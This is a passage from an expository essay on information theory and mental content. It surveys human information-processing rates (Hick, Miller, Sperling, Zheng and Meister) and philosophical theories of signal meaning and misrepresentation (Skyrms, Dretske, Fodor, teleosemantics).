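Here a is the time a person needs even when there is nothing to choose, and b is the extra time for each bit. Zheng and Meister (2024) give Hyman's rate as 5 bits per second in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, so b is about a fifth of a second. Four equally likely lamps have an entropy of 2 bits. If the lamps instead have the same probabilities as Shannon's four letters (1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8), the entropy is 1.75 bits. By Hyman's rule, people should then react about 0.05 seconds faster on average, even though the number of lamps is the same.

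The logarithm does not establish that the person is a channel working at full capacity. *Information-Theoretic Neural Decoding Reproduces Several Laws of Human Behavior* quotes Donald Laming, another psychologist, who objected that showing people one stimulus at a time "affords no opportunity for the sophisticated coding on which Shannon's theorem depends". He was right about the theorem, because someone who has to answer each lamp immediately cannot collect a long batch of signals first. The logarithm could also have a simpler cause. A person who narrowed down the lamps by halves, first left or right and then upper or lower, would need one more step each time the number of lamps doubled.

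### Tones, digits and words

In *The Magical Number Seven, Plus or Minus Two* (1956), George Miller reviewed experiments without time pressure. In one, by Irwin Pollack, listeners heard one tone at a time and identified it by number. They almost never confused two or three different tones, but with five or more they often made mistakes. As Pollack added tones, the mutual information between the tones and the answers rose to about 2.5 bits and then stopped rising. This is about what a listener would achieve by sorting the tones perfectly into six classes. Fourteen equally likely tones have an entropy of 3.8 bits, but the answers still provided only about 2.5 bits of information about them.

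Spreading the tones over a much wider range of pitch hardly helped. People can tell apart two tones heard in succession even when they are very close in pitch, so the ear was not the obstacle. Miller found roughly similar limits for other single judgements, such as 1.9 bits for how salty a solution tastes and 3.25 bits for the position of a pointer on a line.

Miller concluded that short-term memory is limited by the number of "chunks", meaning units already familiar to the person, rather than by the number of bits. People can repeat back about nine binary digits, which carry 9 bits, but they can also repeat about five words drawn at random from a list of a thousand, which carry about 50 bits. The psychologist Sidney Smith taught himself to rename each group of five binary digits as a single number, and could then repeat about forty binary digits. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal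 Model?* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) points out that chess masters similarly recall positions by chunks that novices lack. Predicting how much someone will remember therefore requires knowing what they have learned, and the probabilities of the stimuli do not provide that information.

### Why psychologists dropped the theory

Within about twenty years most psychologists had stopped using Shannon's theory. R. Duncan Luce, a mathematical psychologist, explained why in *Whatever Happened to Information Theory in Psychology?* (2003). In Shannon's theory the possible outcomes have no structure, which is why reversing the alarm code left the number of bits unchanged. But the stimuli in psychological experiments have structure. Tones, for example, run from low to high, and some are closer together than others.

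Suppose there are four equally likely tones, with an entropy of 2 bits. One listener cannot tell the two lowest tones apart, or the two highest, but makes no other mistakes. Another confuses only the lowest tone with the third and the second with the fourth. Both listeners' answers provide exactly 1 bit about the tones, so this measurement does not distinguish the first listener, who has ordinary but rather poor hearing, from the second, whose errors would greatly surprise psychologists.

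Reaction times raise the same problem. In 1959 J. A. Leonard had people respond with whichever finger felt a vibration, and using more than two fingers hardly slowed them down. Adding fingers raised the entropy, just as adding lamps does, but the match between stimulus and response was so direct that the extra entropy made little difference.

Luce's point does not show that the calculations were wrong. A psychologist who knows that tones provide 2.5 bits still has to explain why people confuse neighbouring tones, and the explanation will depend on the tones' order and spacing. Rate-distortion theory can treat some confusions as worse than others, but someone has to supply the distances. *Information Theory and Cognition*, a review of the field, adds that Shannon's theory was hard to apply because it concerns whole ensembles of messages, while cognition concerns a particular message. Dretske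 set aside Shannon's averages for much the same reason but still found a use for the psychologists' results.

### What a glance takes in

George Sperling's *The Information Available in Brief Visual Presentations* (1960) reports the results that bear most directly on Dretske's view of perception. Sperling flashed twelve consonants, in three rows of four, for a twentieth of a second. When he asked people to report all the letters, they managed four or five, though they often said they had seen more. In other trials, he sounded a high, middle or low tone just after the letters disappeared, to tell people which row to report. They got about three of the four letters right, whichever row he asked for. Since they could not have known which row it would be, about nine of the twelve letters must have been available when the tone sounded. With 21 consonants to choose from, nine letters come to about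 40 bits, compared with about 20 bits for the letters people reported without the tone. The advantage shrank as Sperling delayed the tone, and it was gone when the delay reached about a second.

Dretske cites Sperling and Miller for the view that people are limited mainly by what they can do with sensory information, not by how much the senses supply. In his own example, you glance briefly around a well-lit room and see all 28 people in it. Because you don't count them, you don't come to believe that there are 28, although according to Dretske your experience contained that information.

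Dretske describes this as a difference between two ways of coding information. A signal that carries the information that something is an apple does so in digital form if it carries no more specific information about that thing, and in analog form if it does. A statement that something is an apple is digital, while a photograph is analog because it also shows the apple's colour, its size and the orange beside it. Dretske compares experience to the photograph, though he does not think there are pictures in the head. To recognise the apple as an apple, the brain has to discard the other details. A program for recognising the letter A must likewise ignore the size and slant of each example, or it would only be passing on its input.

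This lets Dretske separate seeing something from knowing what it is. He, his small daughter and his dog can all see the same daisy. He sees that it is a daisy and his daughter sees only that it is a flower, but he supposes that her experience is as rich as his. She lacks the ability to extract from it the information that the flower is a daisy. Another of Sperling's results fits this view. When people saw a mix of letters and digits and were signalled to report only one kind, they did hardly any better than when they reported everything, as if the brain had not yet sorted the characters into kinds. However, some later experimenters did find an advantage.

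The distinction between analog and digital coding does not separate perception from thought, because every signal carries the most specific information it has about its source in digital form. The experience of an apple is analog with respect to its being an apple, but digital with respect to its having exactly the shape, colour and position that the experience registers. By this measure, experiences and beliefs differ only in how much detail they keep, and the senses discard detail too. Zheng and Meister estimate that the retina compresses the visual signal at least tenfold before sending it to the brain, yet nobody thinks the retina has beliefs. Dretske's full account of belief also requires that a brain state acquire its role through learning. That may well exclude the retina, but then it is learning, rather than the form of coding, that distinguishes thought from perception.

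The example of the 28 people also depends on seeing a lot of detail in one glance. Zheng and Meister note that sharpness and colour vision fall off steeply a few degrees from the centre of gaze, and they call the impression of vivid detail everywhere an illusion. If two people near the edge of view would have looked the same as one, the probability that there were 28, given the state of the visual system, is less than 1. By Dretske's definition, that state then does not carry the information that there were 28. Sperling's experiment supports the weaker claim that people briefly have access to more than they can report. Even this may matter little in ordinary life. The psychologist Ralph Haber, whose textbook Dretske quotes in support, argued that such a brief store would be useful only for reading in a lightning storm.

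### Ten bits per second

Zheng and Meister, neuroscientists at the California Institute of Technology, revisited earlier measurements and added new ones. They estimate that human behaviour runs at about 10 bits per second, while the senses take in about a billion.

Their first example is a typist copying a manuscript at 120 words per minute, or about ten characters per second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about 1 bit, which gives 10 bits per second. Meister puts it another way in The Transmitter's *Explaining ‘the largest unexplained number in brain science’*: in the next second the typist could produce about 1,000 different strings of letters, and log₂ 1,000 is about 10. The general formula is a form of mutual information:

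I = H(A) − H(A|C)

A is what the person does in the next second, and C is the context, meaning the task and everything the person has done so far. The second term is zero if the person makes no mistakes.

| Task | What Zheng and Meister counted | Bits per second |
|---|---|---|
| Memorising binary digits | 1,467 digits in 5 minutes | 4.9 |
| Typing English | 10 characters per second, 1 bit each | 10 |
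| Inspecting a Rubik's cube before solving it blindfolded | 65 bits in 5.5 seconds | 11.8 |
| Memorising a shuffled pack of cards | 226 bits in 12.74 seconds | 17.7 |
| Reading English | 28 to 45 characters per second, 1 bit each | 28–45 |

The cube solver spends most of the 5.5 seconds looking, so slow fingers do not explain these figures. But the figures vary a good deal depending on what one counts, and ten bits per second is best read as an order of magnitude. A study of speech in 17 languages gives 39 bits per second, while Zheng and Meister's method for typing, applied to a lecturer who speaks 160 words per minute, gives 13. They acknowledge that the figure of 39 includes much of the redundancy of language.

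"The Unbearable Slowness of Being", by Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister, estimates the capacity of the eye from its cones, the cells that respond to colour and daylight. The voltage of a cone can take about 100 distinguishable levels and can change about 20 times per second, which gives it a capacity of about 270 bits per second. One eye has six million cones, so its capacity is 1.6 billion bits per second. The paper estimates that human behaviour has an information rate of about 10 bits per second. Rounding the eye's capacity to a billion gives a ratio of 100 million between the two, which Meister calls "the largest unexplained number in brain science".

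This ratio depends on where one measures the inflow. Zheng and Meister put the capacity of the optic nerve at 100 million bits per second or less. *The restless brain* reports that only a million bits per second leave the retina and 10,000 reach the input layer of the visual cortex. With the last figure, the ratio of inflow to behaviour falls to about a thousand.

Zheng and Meister also apply different rules to the two sides of the ratio. They ignore whether a typist strikes a key in 91 or 92 milliseconds, because it makes no difference to the text. This is reasonable, since without a task there is no natural limit to how finely one can divide up actions. The movement of scratching a toe, for example, could be measured in centimetres or in microns. But on the sensory side they include every difference in light that the cones could register, whether or not it matters to typing. They also treat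 the cones as independent, although neighbouring cones usually receive similar light. Some of the gap therefore comes from comparing everything the eye could transmit with the little that one task requires.

In a published comment that Xie and Alanwar describe, the neuroscientists Britton Sauerbrei and Andrew Pruszynski object that the limit seems to hold for deliberate cognition but not for the unconscious control of movement, which engages most of the neurons in the central nervous system. Zheng and Meister discuss unconscious processing mainly in connection with learning. For example, kittens raised among vertical stripes adapt to seeing lines within a range of 40 degrees instead of 180, and learning this takes only log₂ (180/40), or about 2 bits. This does not answer the objection about movement. If a hiker's task is to stay upright on loose stones, small adjustments of the leg muscles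 matter to the task, so by Zheng and Meister's own rule they should count.

In *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, Jiang (2026) accepts the figure as a measure of how fast people make high-level choices. A practised cube solver chooses only a few turns per second, and trained movements, touch and the cube's mechanism do the rest. Similarly, a few words of conversation can produce a rich understanding because the speakers already share a language, a history and a situation, so the words only need to pick out parts of what both know.

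Zheng and Meister think the feeling that our inner life runs much faster than our speech is another illusion. Jiang leaves the question open because all the estimates come from behaviour. That caution seems right, because if Sperling had asked people only to report every letter, he would have concluded that they took in half as much as they did.

### Limits and contents

The data-processing inequality implies that, in Pollack's experiment, no stage between the ear and the answer can carry less information about the tone than the answer does. Each stage must therefore carry at least 2.5 bits, and earlier stages may carry far more. Measurements of behaviour thus set a minimum for the information a person takes in, but they set a maximum only for the whole route from stimulus to response in a particular task. Setting a maximum for what someone can see requires measuring an early stage, such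 as the optic nerve. If an optic nerve can carry at most 100 million bits per second, nobody can learn about a scene through that eye any faster.

Limits of this kind can refute a theory of perception that requires more information than a stage can carry, but they cannot determine what anyone perceives. If half the flowers in a garden are daisies and half are white, a visitor who notices only which are daisies takes in 1 bit per flower, and so does one who notices only which are white. A rate is even less specific, because very different activities can have the same rate. Zheng and Meister estimate that a single neuron in the cortex transmits about 10 bits per second, as much as the typist copying a manuscript.

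Zheng and Meister could say what the typist's bits were about because the typist's task determined that the choice of key mattered and the force of the keystroke did not. The visitors to the garden have no such task, so anyone who wants to say what they see must find something else that determines which differences between flowers their brain states represent.

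## Can a signal's content be a list of changes in probability?

A rate in bits does not show what the bits are about, partly because it is an average, which discards detail. The American philosopher Brian Skyrms proposed treating the figures behind the average as the signal's content. He published the idea in a 2010 book that had circulated in draft as Skyrms (2008), *Signals*. *The Semantics Latent in Shannon Information* (Isaac, 2017) defends the idea and concludes that Shannon's theory contained a theory of content all along.

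### Before the averaging

On this proposal, a signal's content is a vector, meaning an ordered list of numbers, with one entry for each possible state of the world. For a signal y, the entry for state x is

log₂ ( p(x|y) / p(x) )

This is the formula of Fano's that Scarantino used for single signals. The entry is positive if the signal makes the state more likely, negative if it makes the state less likely, and zero if it leaves the state's probability unchanged.

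The alarm call triples the probability of a predator, from 0.25 to 0.75, and divides the probability of no predator by three. Since log₂ 3 is 1.58, the call's vector is (+1.58, −1.58), with the entry for a predator first. The vector for silence is (−2.81, +0.36). If the animal reverses its code, the two vectors change places, but the mutual information stays at 0.412 bits. So a sign of danger and a sign of safety have different vectors even when the amount of information is the same.

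Some signals rule states out completely. If four states are equally likely and a signal leaves only the second possible, its vector is (−∞, 2, −∞, −∞), because the logarithm falls without limit as a probability approaches zero. Skyrms calls this special case propositional content. Philosophers often identify what a sentence says with the set of possible situations in which it is true, and here that set consists of the states whose entry is not −∞. Carnap and Bar-Hillel's sentences and Dretske's signals fit this pattern. The alarm call does not, because it leaves both states possible. Shea, Godfrey-Smith and Cao (2017) point out in *Content in Simple Signalling Systems* that a verbal summary of the remaining states would then be vacuous. For the call, it would be "predator or no predator".

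People often describe information as a reduction in uncertainty. By that standard the call provides nothing, since the entropy is 0.811 bits both before and after it. Relative entropy, which the statisticians Solomon Kullback and Richard Leibler introduced in 1951, measures instead how far the new probabilities depart from the old ones:

D = Σ p(x|y) log₂ ( p(x|y) / p(x) )

This is the average of the vector's entries, each weighted by the new probability of its state. For the call it is 0.75 × 1.58 − 0.25 × 1.58, or 0.79 bits. Averaging this quantity over the signals gives the mutual information.

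| Signal | How often | Vector | Fall in entropy | Relative entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Call | 0.3 | (+1.58, −1.58) | 0 | 0.792 |
| Silence | 0.7 | (−2.81, +0.36) | 0.589 | 0.249 |
| Weighted average | | | 0.412 | 0.412 |

The last two columns have the same average, but the call adds to that average only in the relative entropy column. But relative entropy does not show which states became more likely. Figdor's *Shannon + Friston = Content* repeats an example from Skyrms with two equally likely states. One signal changes their probabilities to 0.9 and 0.1, and another changes them to 0.1 and 0.9. Both signals have a relative entropy of 0.53 bits, but their vectors are (+0.85, −2.32) and (−2.32, +0.85).

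### Weighing evidence in wartime

Isaac traces the vector back to Bletchley Park, the British code-breaking centre of the Second World War. Alan Turing and his colleagues, among them the statistician I. J. Good, had to infer the Enigma machine's daily settings from coded German messages. Turing therefore had to work out how strongly a string of letters favoured one hypothesis over another, whereas Shannon's engineers could ignore what a message meant.

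He explained his method in a wartime paper now available as Turing (2015), *The Applications of Probability to Cryptography*. In one example, the hypothesis is that a man died of heart failure, and the first piece of evidence is that he died in bed. Two thirds of men who die of heart failure do so in bed, compared with a quarter of men who die of other causes. The evidence therefore multiplies the odds of heart failure by 8/3. Turing took ten times the base-10 logarithm of this factor and called the unit a deciban. Dying in bed scores 4.3 decibans. The man's father died of heart failure, which scores 3.8, and the man's own bedroom was on the ground floor, which scores 10. If the three facts are independent among men who died of heart failure, and also among the rest, the scores add up to 18.1 decibans, which multiplies the odds by about 64.

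Isaac credits Turing and Good with the ratio used in the vector, but Turing's score is slightly different because it compares how probable the evidence is if the hypothesis is true with how probable it is if the hypothesis is false. For the alarm call, the factor is 0.9 / 0.1, or 9, whose logarithm is 9.5 decibans, or 3.17 bits. This is the difference between the vector's two entries. The difference depends only on how reliable the animal is, whereas the entries also depend on how common predators are. The call's vector is (+2.68, −0.49) in winter, when predators visit with probability 0.05, and (+0.97, −2.20) in summer, when the probability is 0.45, but the difference is 3.17 bits in both seasons. In *Weight of Evidence*, Good wrote that "evidence" and "information" are related but do not have identical meanings.

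### Signals that start without meaning

Skyrms also wanted to explain how signals get their content. He used a model that the philosopher David Lewis introduced in 1969. Lewis wanted to defend the idea that words have their meanings by convention, which W. V. Quine had attacked (Planer and Godfrey-Smith, 2020, *Communication and Representation Understood as Sender-Receiver Coordination*). One of Lewis's examples comes from the American Revolution. A church sexton in Boston watched the British army and was to hang one lantern in the steeple if it came by land and two if it came by sea. Paul Revere watched for the lanterns from the opposite shore, ready to ride out with the right warning.

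In a signalling game, chance selects a state of the world. The sender sees the state and sends a signal. The receiver sees only the signal and chooses an act. In the simplest version, both players gain if the act suits the state, and neither gains otherwise. If the sender's and receiver's rules together ensure that the act always suits the state, Lewis called the pair of rules a signalling system. The opposite lantern code would have worked just as well, so nothing about the lanterns determined what they meant.

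Lewis assumed that the players were rational and knew a good deal about each other. Skyrms replaced their reasoning with natural selection or simple learning. In his basic model of selection, rules spread according to how well they do:

growth in a rule's share = its share × (its average payoff − the population's average payoff)

Suppose two states are equally likely, 60% of senders use one code, and 60% of receivers read signals by the same code. The rest use the opposite code. Senders who use the majority code succeed 60% of the time and the others 40%, for an average of 52%. The majority code therefore spreads among senders, and it spreads among receivers for the same reason. Its advantage grows as it becomes more common, until everyone uses it. If the opposite code had started with the majority, it would have taken over instead. Some mixtures are exactly balanced, but any small disturbance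 upsets them, so almost every starting point leads to a signalling system.

Learning can do the same without anyone having a whole code in mind. In Skyrms's model, the sender has an urn for each state, containing balls that stand for signals, and the receiver has an urn for each signal, containing balls that stand for acts. The sender draws a ball from the urn for the current state and sends the signal it stands for. The receiver then draws a ball from the urn for that signal and performs the act it stands for. If the act suits the state, each player puts the ball back with another of the same kind.

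Suppose each urn starts with one ball of each kind. Every signal is then equally likely in every state, so every vector is (0, 0). If the first round succeeds with signal 1 in state 1, the sender's urn for state 1 then has two balls for signal 1 and one for signal 2. The probability of state 1 given signal 1 rises from 0.5 to 0.571, and the signal's vector becomes (+0.19, −0.22). Skyrms and three colleagues proved in 2008 that, with two equally likely states, this process leads to a signalling system with probability 1. Each signal's vector then has one entry of 1 and one of −∞.

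The result depends on the states being equally likely. In the published *Signals*, Skyrms introduces unequal probabilities as "bad news". In the clearing, a listener who ignores all calls and acts as if there were no predator is right 75% of the time. If the calls do not yet mean anything and come at random 30% of the time, a listener who treats them as warnings is right only 60% of the time. If both kinds of mistake are equally harmful, selection favours ignoring the calls, and an animal that began to call usefully would gain nothing. With equally likely states, following a meaningless signal does no harm, because the listener is right half the time either way. In a review of *Signals*, Paternotte also notes that small changes to a game can greatly alter what evolves. Skyrms has therefore shown that signals can acquire content without prior meaning, but not that they generally will.

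### Is this a theory of meaning?

Isaac thinks a theory of meaning has to assign each signal one object that captures everything the signal conveys and can match or fail to match the world. The vectors meet this condition. It may seem odd for a call to mean a list of numbers, but Isaac replies that a set of possible worlds is also just a mathematical object until someone interprets it. The vectors also allow meanings to be more or less similar. Dark clouds and low air pressure both make rain more likely, so their vectors are close together. Isaac also draws support from studies that calculated comparable vectors for words and used them to answer questions about word meaning.

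Meaning also has a direction, since the word "dog" refers to dogs but dogs do not refer to the word. Isaac accounts for this by saying that an event means a change in probabilities, while the change does not mean the event. That is true, but it does not distinguish calls from predators. A predator's presence triples the probability of a call, from 0.3 to 0.9, so the entry for a call in the predator's vector is +1.58, the same as the entry for a predator in the call's vector. The two entries are always equal, because p(x|y) / p(x) = p(y|x) / p(y).

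Isaac accepts that every event has a content and considers this a merit of the theory. On his view, organisms divide events into signs and things signified, depending on what they can detect and what matters to them, and the division can be reversed. We usually infer fire from smoke, but someone who sees flames through the window of a fire-resistant door may take the fire as a sign of smoke and cover their face before opening it. This is a reasonable account of natural signs, but it means the vectors do not explain why an alarm call is about predators and not the other way round.

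The vectors also do not combine as the meanings of sentences do. Someone who understands a sentence and the word "not" can understand the sentence's negation. In the clearing, silence is the absence of a call, but reversing the signs of the call's vector does not give the vector for silence, which is (−2.81, +0.36). There is a similar problem with "and", because the vectors of two calls do not determine the vector of the pair. Suppose a second animal's call has the same vector as the first one's. If the second animal copies the first perfectly, hearing both calls gives (+1.58, −1.58), the same as hearing one. If it watches the clearing for itself and makes its mistakes independently, the probability of a predator given both calls is 0.964, and the vector is (+1.95, −4.39).

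Isaac replies that requiring meanings to combine would be "logico-chauvinism" and would also rule out theories on which a word's meaning depends on its context or on the whole language. This reply is fair for a single alarm call, which has no meaningful parts, but less convincing for language, because any theory of what sentences mean has to allow for people understanding sentences they have never heard before.

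Skyrms thought that the information in a complex signal is a function of the information in its parts. LaCroix (2025), in *Information and Meaning in the Evolution of Compositional Signals*, argues that this is true only for the senders. In LaCroix's model there are four equally likely states and two senders, each with two signals. One sender's signal has the vector (1, 1, −∞, −∞) and the other's has (1, −∞, 1, −∞). Adding them entry by entry gives (2, −∞, −∞, −∞), so together they identify the first state. Suppose the second sender then replaces its signal with a new one. The receiver has learned what to do for each pair of signals separately, so it has to start again with the new pair and choose at random. Signals also have vectors for the receiver's acts, and the new pair's is (0, 0, 0, 0). If the receiver had understood the parts, the first signal would still have narrowed the four acts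 to two, and the vector would be (1, 1, −∞, −∞).

### Changes or new probabilities?

Figdor quotes a simpler objection from Peter Godfrey-Smith's review of Skyrms's book. Godfrey-Smith argued that a receiver that can work out from a signal which states are likely gains nothing from also knowing how much their probabilities changed. The content of the alarm call would then be the new probabilities themselves, (0.75, 0.25). This view is appealing because an animal deciding whether to run needs to know how likely a predator is after the call. The call's entry for a predator is higher in winter (+2.68) than in summer (+0.97), even though a predator is less likely after a winter call (0.32) than after a summer one (0.88).

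Shea and colleagues take a signal's content to be the new probabilities, but they acknowledge a drawback. A sound unrelated to predators would have the content (0.25, 0.75), because those are the probabilities both before and after it. They therefore stipulate that a signal has no informational content if it changes no probabilities. Skyrms's vector needs no such rule, because all its entries would be zero for such a signal.

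Isaac defends the vector by appealing to a method of inference. When evidence limits what the new probabilities can be, the method selects those with the smallest relative entropy from the old ones. Since the vector breaks relative entropy into its parts, Isaac takes it to show exactly what one may infer from a signal. But the method produces a set of new probabilities, so it supports Godfrey-Smith's choice at least as well.

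Figdor offers a different defense of the view that content consists of changes in probability, based on predictive coding. Predictive coding is a theory on which the brain predicts its input and passes on mainly the errors in its predictions. A receiver that already has the old probabilities needs only the correction, so sending only that is efficient. Figdor concludes that such signals are evaluations, which a system uses to adjust itself, and do not represent the world. If so, changes in probability may be the content of some brain signals, but representation still needs a separate explanation.

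The choice between listing the ratios and listing the new probabilities makes little difference to anyone who knows the old probabilities. They can multiply the old probabilities by the ratios in the vector to get the new ones, or divide the new probabilities by the old ones to get the ratios. Godfrey-Smith thought there was probably no need to choose.

### Carrying information and causing actions

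Both kinds of vector depend only on how common the states are and on how the sender responds to them. Shea and colleagues point out that the signals would have the same informational content if receivers always responded with the worst possible act. Skyrms noticed this too, and said that in such a case the information has not been successfully transmitted. The vectors don't capture this difference between success and failure, which depends on the game's payoffs.

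In *Signals that make a Difference*, Calcott, Griffiths and Pocheville find a related gap in Skyrms's account of information flow. Skyrms measures the information signals carry about acts in the same way as the information they carry about states. In the paper's simplest example, an organism performs an act whenever a cue is present, which is 20% of the time. An internal signal connects the cue to the act. The same mechanism also produces a second signal, which is always on when the first is on but has no further effects. By Skyrms's measure, both signals carry 0.72 bits of information about the act, even though switching the second one on or off would never change what the organism does.

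Calcott and colleagues propose measuring mutual information in an imagined experiment. The experimenter holds the state of the world fixed, sets the signal from outside, giving it each value as often as it would normally occur, and measures how much the signal then determines the act. Averaging the results over the states of the world gives 0.72 bits for the first signal and zero for the second.

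The two measures can differ even when both signals affect the act. In another of their examples, two signals copy a cue that is present half the time, and a second cue determines which signal controls the act. If the second cue gives control to one signal 99% of the time, that signal has 0.99 bits of control over the act and the other has 0.01. By Skyrms's measure, each carries 1 bit.

A signal that correlates with behavior without controlling it can still be important. A predator could use the dead-end signal to anticipate what the organism will do. Many animals also send copies of their movement commands to their sensory systems, which helps them tell whether they bumped into something or something bumped into them. A signal also doesn't have to cause anything to carry information about the state of the world. The argument therefore doesn't count against the vectors as a record of what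 an observer could infer.

It does affect Skyrms's claim that evolution creates information. Suppose an animal's tail twitches whenever it calls, but no other animal can see the tail. The twitch has the same vector as the call, and evolution produced both. But only the call makes listeners run, so only the call can explain why selection favoured this behaviour. In terms that Calcott and colleagues take from the philosophy of biology, there was selection for the call but only selection of the twitch, which accompanied it.

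## How can a state that carries information be wrong?

Listeners run when they hear the alarm call, even if the caller has mistaken a falling branch for a hawk. Most people would say such a call is false. Beliefs can be false in the same way, and a theory of content has to explain how. This is the hardest problem for theories that base meaning on correlation, because a signal correlates with everything that triggers it, including falling branches.

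### Horses and cows

The philosopher Jerry Fodor made the problem well known in the 1980s. Suppose that seeing a horse puts someone's brain into a particular state, H, and that on dark nights a cow across the field sometimes causes H too. We would like to say that H means "horse" and that the person is wrong about the cow. Suppose horses cause 95% of the occurrences of H and cows in the dark cause the other 5%. The probability of a horse, given H, is 0.95, so by Dretske's definition H does not carry the information that there is a horse. The probability of a horse or a cow in the dark, given H, is 1, so H does carry that information. If the content of H is the information it carries, H means "horse or cow in the dark", which is true every time H occurs.

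Philosophers call this the disjunction problem, because the state's content becomes a disjunction (a statement joined by "or") that covers everything that sets off the state. In *Propositional content in signalling systems*, Birch uses the example of vervet monkeys, which sometimes give their leopard alarm when they see a cheetah. By this reasoning, the call means "leopard or cheetah" and is true even when the animal is a cheetah.

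Skyrms's more flexible theory has the same difficulty. For a signal's propositional content to be false, the signal would have to occur in a state it excludes, which is a state with zero probability given the signal. But Birch points out that Skyrms identifies probabilities with actual frequencies. If the signal ever occurs in a state, that state's probability given the signal is above zero, so the signal does not exclude it.

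Requiring a probability of only 0.95 would let H mean "horse" and be wrong one time in twenty. Birch rejects this because it gives up Dretske's principles about copying and combining information. It also fails for signals that are usually wrong. Skyrms and Barrett (2019) note in *Propositional content in signals* that most alarm calls in some species are false. No threshold above one half would let those calls mean "predator".

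### Errors after training

Dretske knew that beliefs could be false although information could not, so in 1981 he proposed that a state's content depends on the information it carried while the person was learning. He compared this to a map, on which blue ink means water because map-makers use it to carry that information. A patch of blue in the wrong place still means water. Similarly, a child learning what birds are sees birds and other things, and adults correct the child's mistakes. Eventually some state in the child's brain responds to the information that something is a bird. If the child later sees an aeroplane and says "bird", the same type of state occurs without that information, and the child has a false belief.

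Fodor replied in 1984 that there is no principled moment at which learning ends and mistakes begin, and that the solution would fail even if there were. Suppose a child learns about horses only in daylight. If someone had shown the child a cow in the dark during the lessons, the cow would have set off the same state as the horses did. Dretske's information depends on what could set the state off, not only on what did. So even during the lessons, the state carried only the information that there was either a horse or a cow in the dark.

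Dretske could answer that the teacher would have corrected the child about the cow. That may be true, but then the teacher's corrections determine the content, and the teacher must already be able to think about horses. An animal that learns alone has no teacher, though going hungry after a mistake can play a similar role. But appealing to that means explaining the state's content by what the state is useful for as well as what it correlates with.

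### Asymmetric dependence

Fodor's own solution, from 1987, uses neither learning nor usefulness. A cow in the dark causes H only because it looks like a horse, so the mistake seems to depend on the correct response. Fodor expressed this as two claims about what would happen if one of the connections were missing:

- If horses did not cause H, cows in the dark would not cause it either.
- If cows in the dark did not cause H, horses still would.

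He called this asymmetric dependence. H means "horse" because its connection with cows depends on its connection with horses. H could therefore mean "horse" even if cows seen in the dark caused it more often than horses did.

But the first claim can be true or false depending on how the connection between horses and H fails. If horses did not cause H because they all looked like camels, a cow in the dark would look just as it does now, so it would presumably still cause H. If instead the brain stopped responding to horse-like shapes, neither animal would cause H, but this would not show which connection depends on the other. Some changes give the result Fodor wants, but it is hard to say why those are the relevant ones without assuming that H is about horses. Fodor held that he only had to state a sufficient condition for meaning, not explain why it held, but the condition is of little use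 unless one can tell when it is met. The probabilities do not help, because they record how often horses and cows occur with H, not what would happen if horses looked like camels.

### What a state is supposed to do

A heart that has stopped still has the function of pumping blood. Likewise, if a brain state can have the function of indicating horses, it can keep that function even when it fails to indicate them. Dretske took this approach in a 1988 book. In his revised theory, an animal has an internal state that indicates something, such as the presence of food. Through learning, the state comes to control a movement because of what it indicates, and so it acquires the function of indicating it. If the state later occurs when there is no food, it is in error.

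Theories of this kind are called teleosemantics. In Ruth Millikan's version, content depends mainly on how a state's user benefits from it. Withrington, in *Teleosemantics and Animal Communication*, explains the theory using the vervets. A trait's function is the effect for which natural selection favoured it. Running up a tree helps a monkey escape a leopard but makes it more vulnerable to an eagle, so this response to the leopard alarm helped only when there was a leopard or a similar predator. That condition explains the response's past success, so it is the call's content. Young vervets often give the eagle alarm for harmless birds, and these calls are false because there is no eagle or similar predator.

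On this view, a signal can be wrong most of the time. As Shea and colleagues observe, the vervets' snake alarm can mean "snake" even if snakes are rare and many calls are false alarms. Its meaning depends on which occasions explain why monkeys still give the call and respond to it, and a table of probabilities does not contain this explanation.

Birch doubts that functions can explain all false signals. When an animal gives a false predator alarm to steal a rival's food, nothing in the animal has malfunctioned. This is a problem for theories that treat every misrepresentation as a failure by the sender, but less so for Millikan, for whom a signal's content depends on what the receiver needs to be the case. Birch also argues that selection would rarely give a signal the function of ruling out a state completely, since a listener can respond well to a call that merely makes a leopard likely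 enough. This counts against keeping Dretske's requirement of certainty by saying that signals have the function of meeting it.

### A duplicate without a history

In 1987 the philosopher Donald Davidson imagined lightning striking a dead tree in a swamp and, by coincidence, rearranging its matter into an exact copy of Davidson. The copy, known as Swampman, walks out of the swamp and appears to recognise Davidson's friends. But it has never learned anything and has no ancestors. If functions come from learning or natural selection, none of its states has a function, so it has no beliefs.

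Many philosophers find this hard to accept. Suppose Swampman sees a cow in the dark and walks towards it carrying a saddle. The obvious explanation is that Swampman has mistaken the cow for a horse, but teleosemantics does not allow this. A purely informational theory does give Swampman's states contents, since the states correlate with things around Swampman, but those contents are never false.

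David Papineau, another defender of teleosemantics, replies that the theory is about what beliefs actually are, as chemistry is about what water actually is, so an imaginary creature need not be a counterexample. This reply is reasonable if the aim is to explain how signals and beliefs came to exist, but less satisfying if it is to explain what a creature does now, because Swampman behaves exactly as Davidson would.

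Peter Godfrey-Smith has proposed a version that needs less history. As Skyrms and Barrett report, he looks at what keeps a signal in use rather than why it first evolved. One advantage is that signals can change their meaning over time. Swampman would still have no beliefs on its first evening, but it could acquire them once success and failure had begun to shape its habits.

### Which function?

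The other main objection is that a trait's history often fits several functions equally well. A frog snaps at small moving things. In its ancestors' environment, most of these were insects, and insects were nutritious, so the detector helped them find small moving objects, prey and food at once. Experimenters can separate the three by dangling a piece of meat or a plastic dummy in front of a frog.

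| If the frog's state means | Snapping at a fly is | Snapping at dangled meat is | Snapping at a dummy is |
|---|---|---|---|
| small moving object | correct | correct | correct |
| prey animal | correct | a mistake | a mistake |
| frog food | correct | correct | a mistake |

So we can't tell when the frog is wrong until we know which function the state has. If it has the first function, none of these snaps is an error, and the disjunction problem returns.

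Millikan at first took the frog's state to represent edible bugs, and later frog food, because food is what benefits the frog. Karen Neander objected that a theory based on benefits makes contents far too specific. Millikan held that a male hoverfly's mate detector represents female hoverflies. But only matings with fertile females that lived long enough to reproduce could explain why selection favoured the detector. By Millikan's own standard, the detector should represent something like "fertile female that will not be eaten soon".

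Millikan answered that the detector is not sensitive to signs of fertility. Withrington replies that Millikan understands sensitivity as correlation, and that the detector did correlate with fertility on the occasions that mattered. The vervets' alarm call has a similar problem, because a leopard that has just eaten is usually no threat. If the content had to match the benefit exactly, the call would mean something like "hungry leopard, or one with cubs to feed", and a call about a well-fed leopard would be false.

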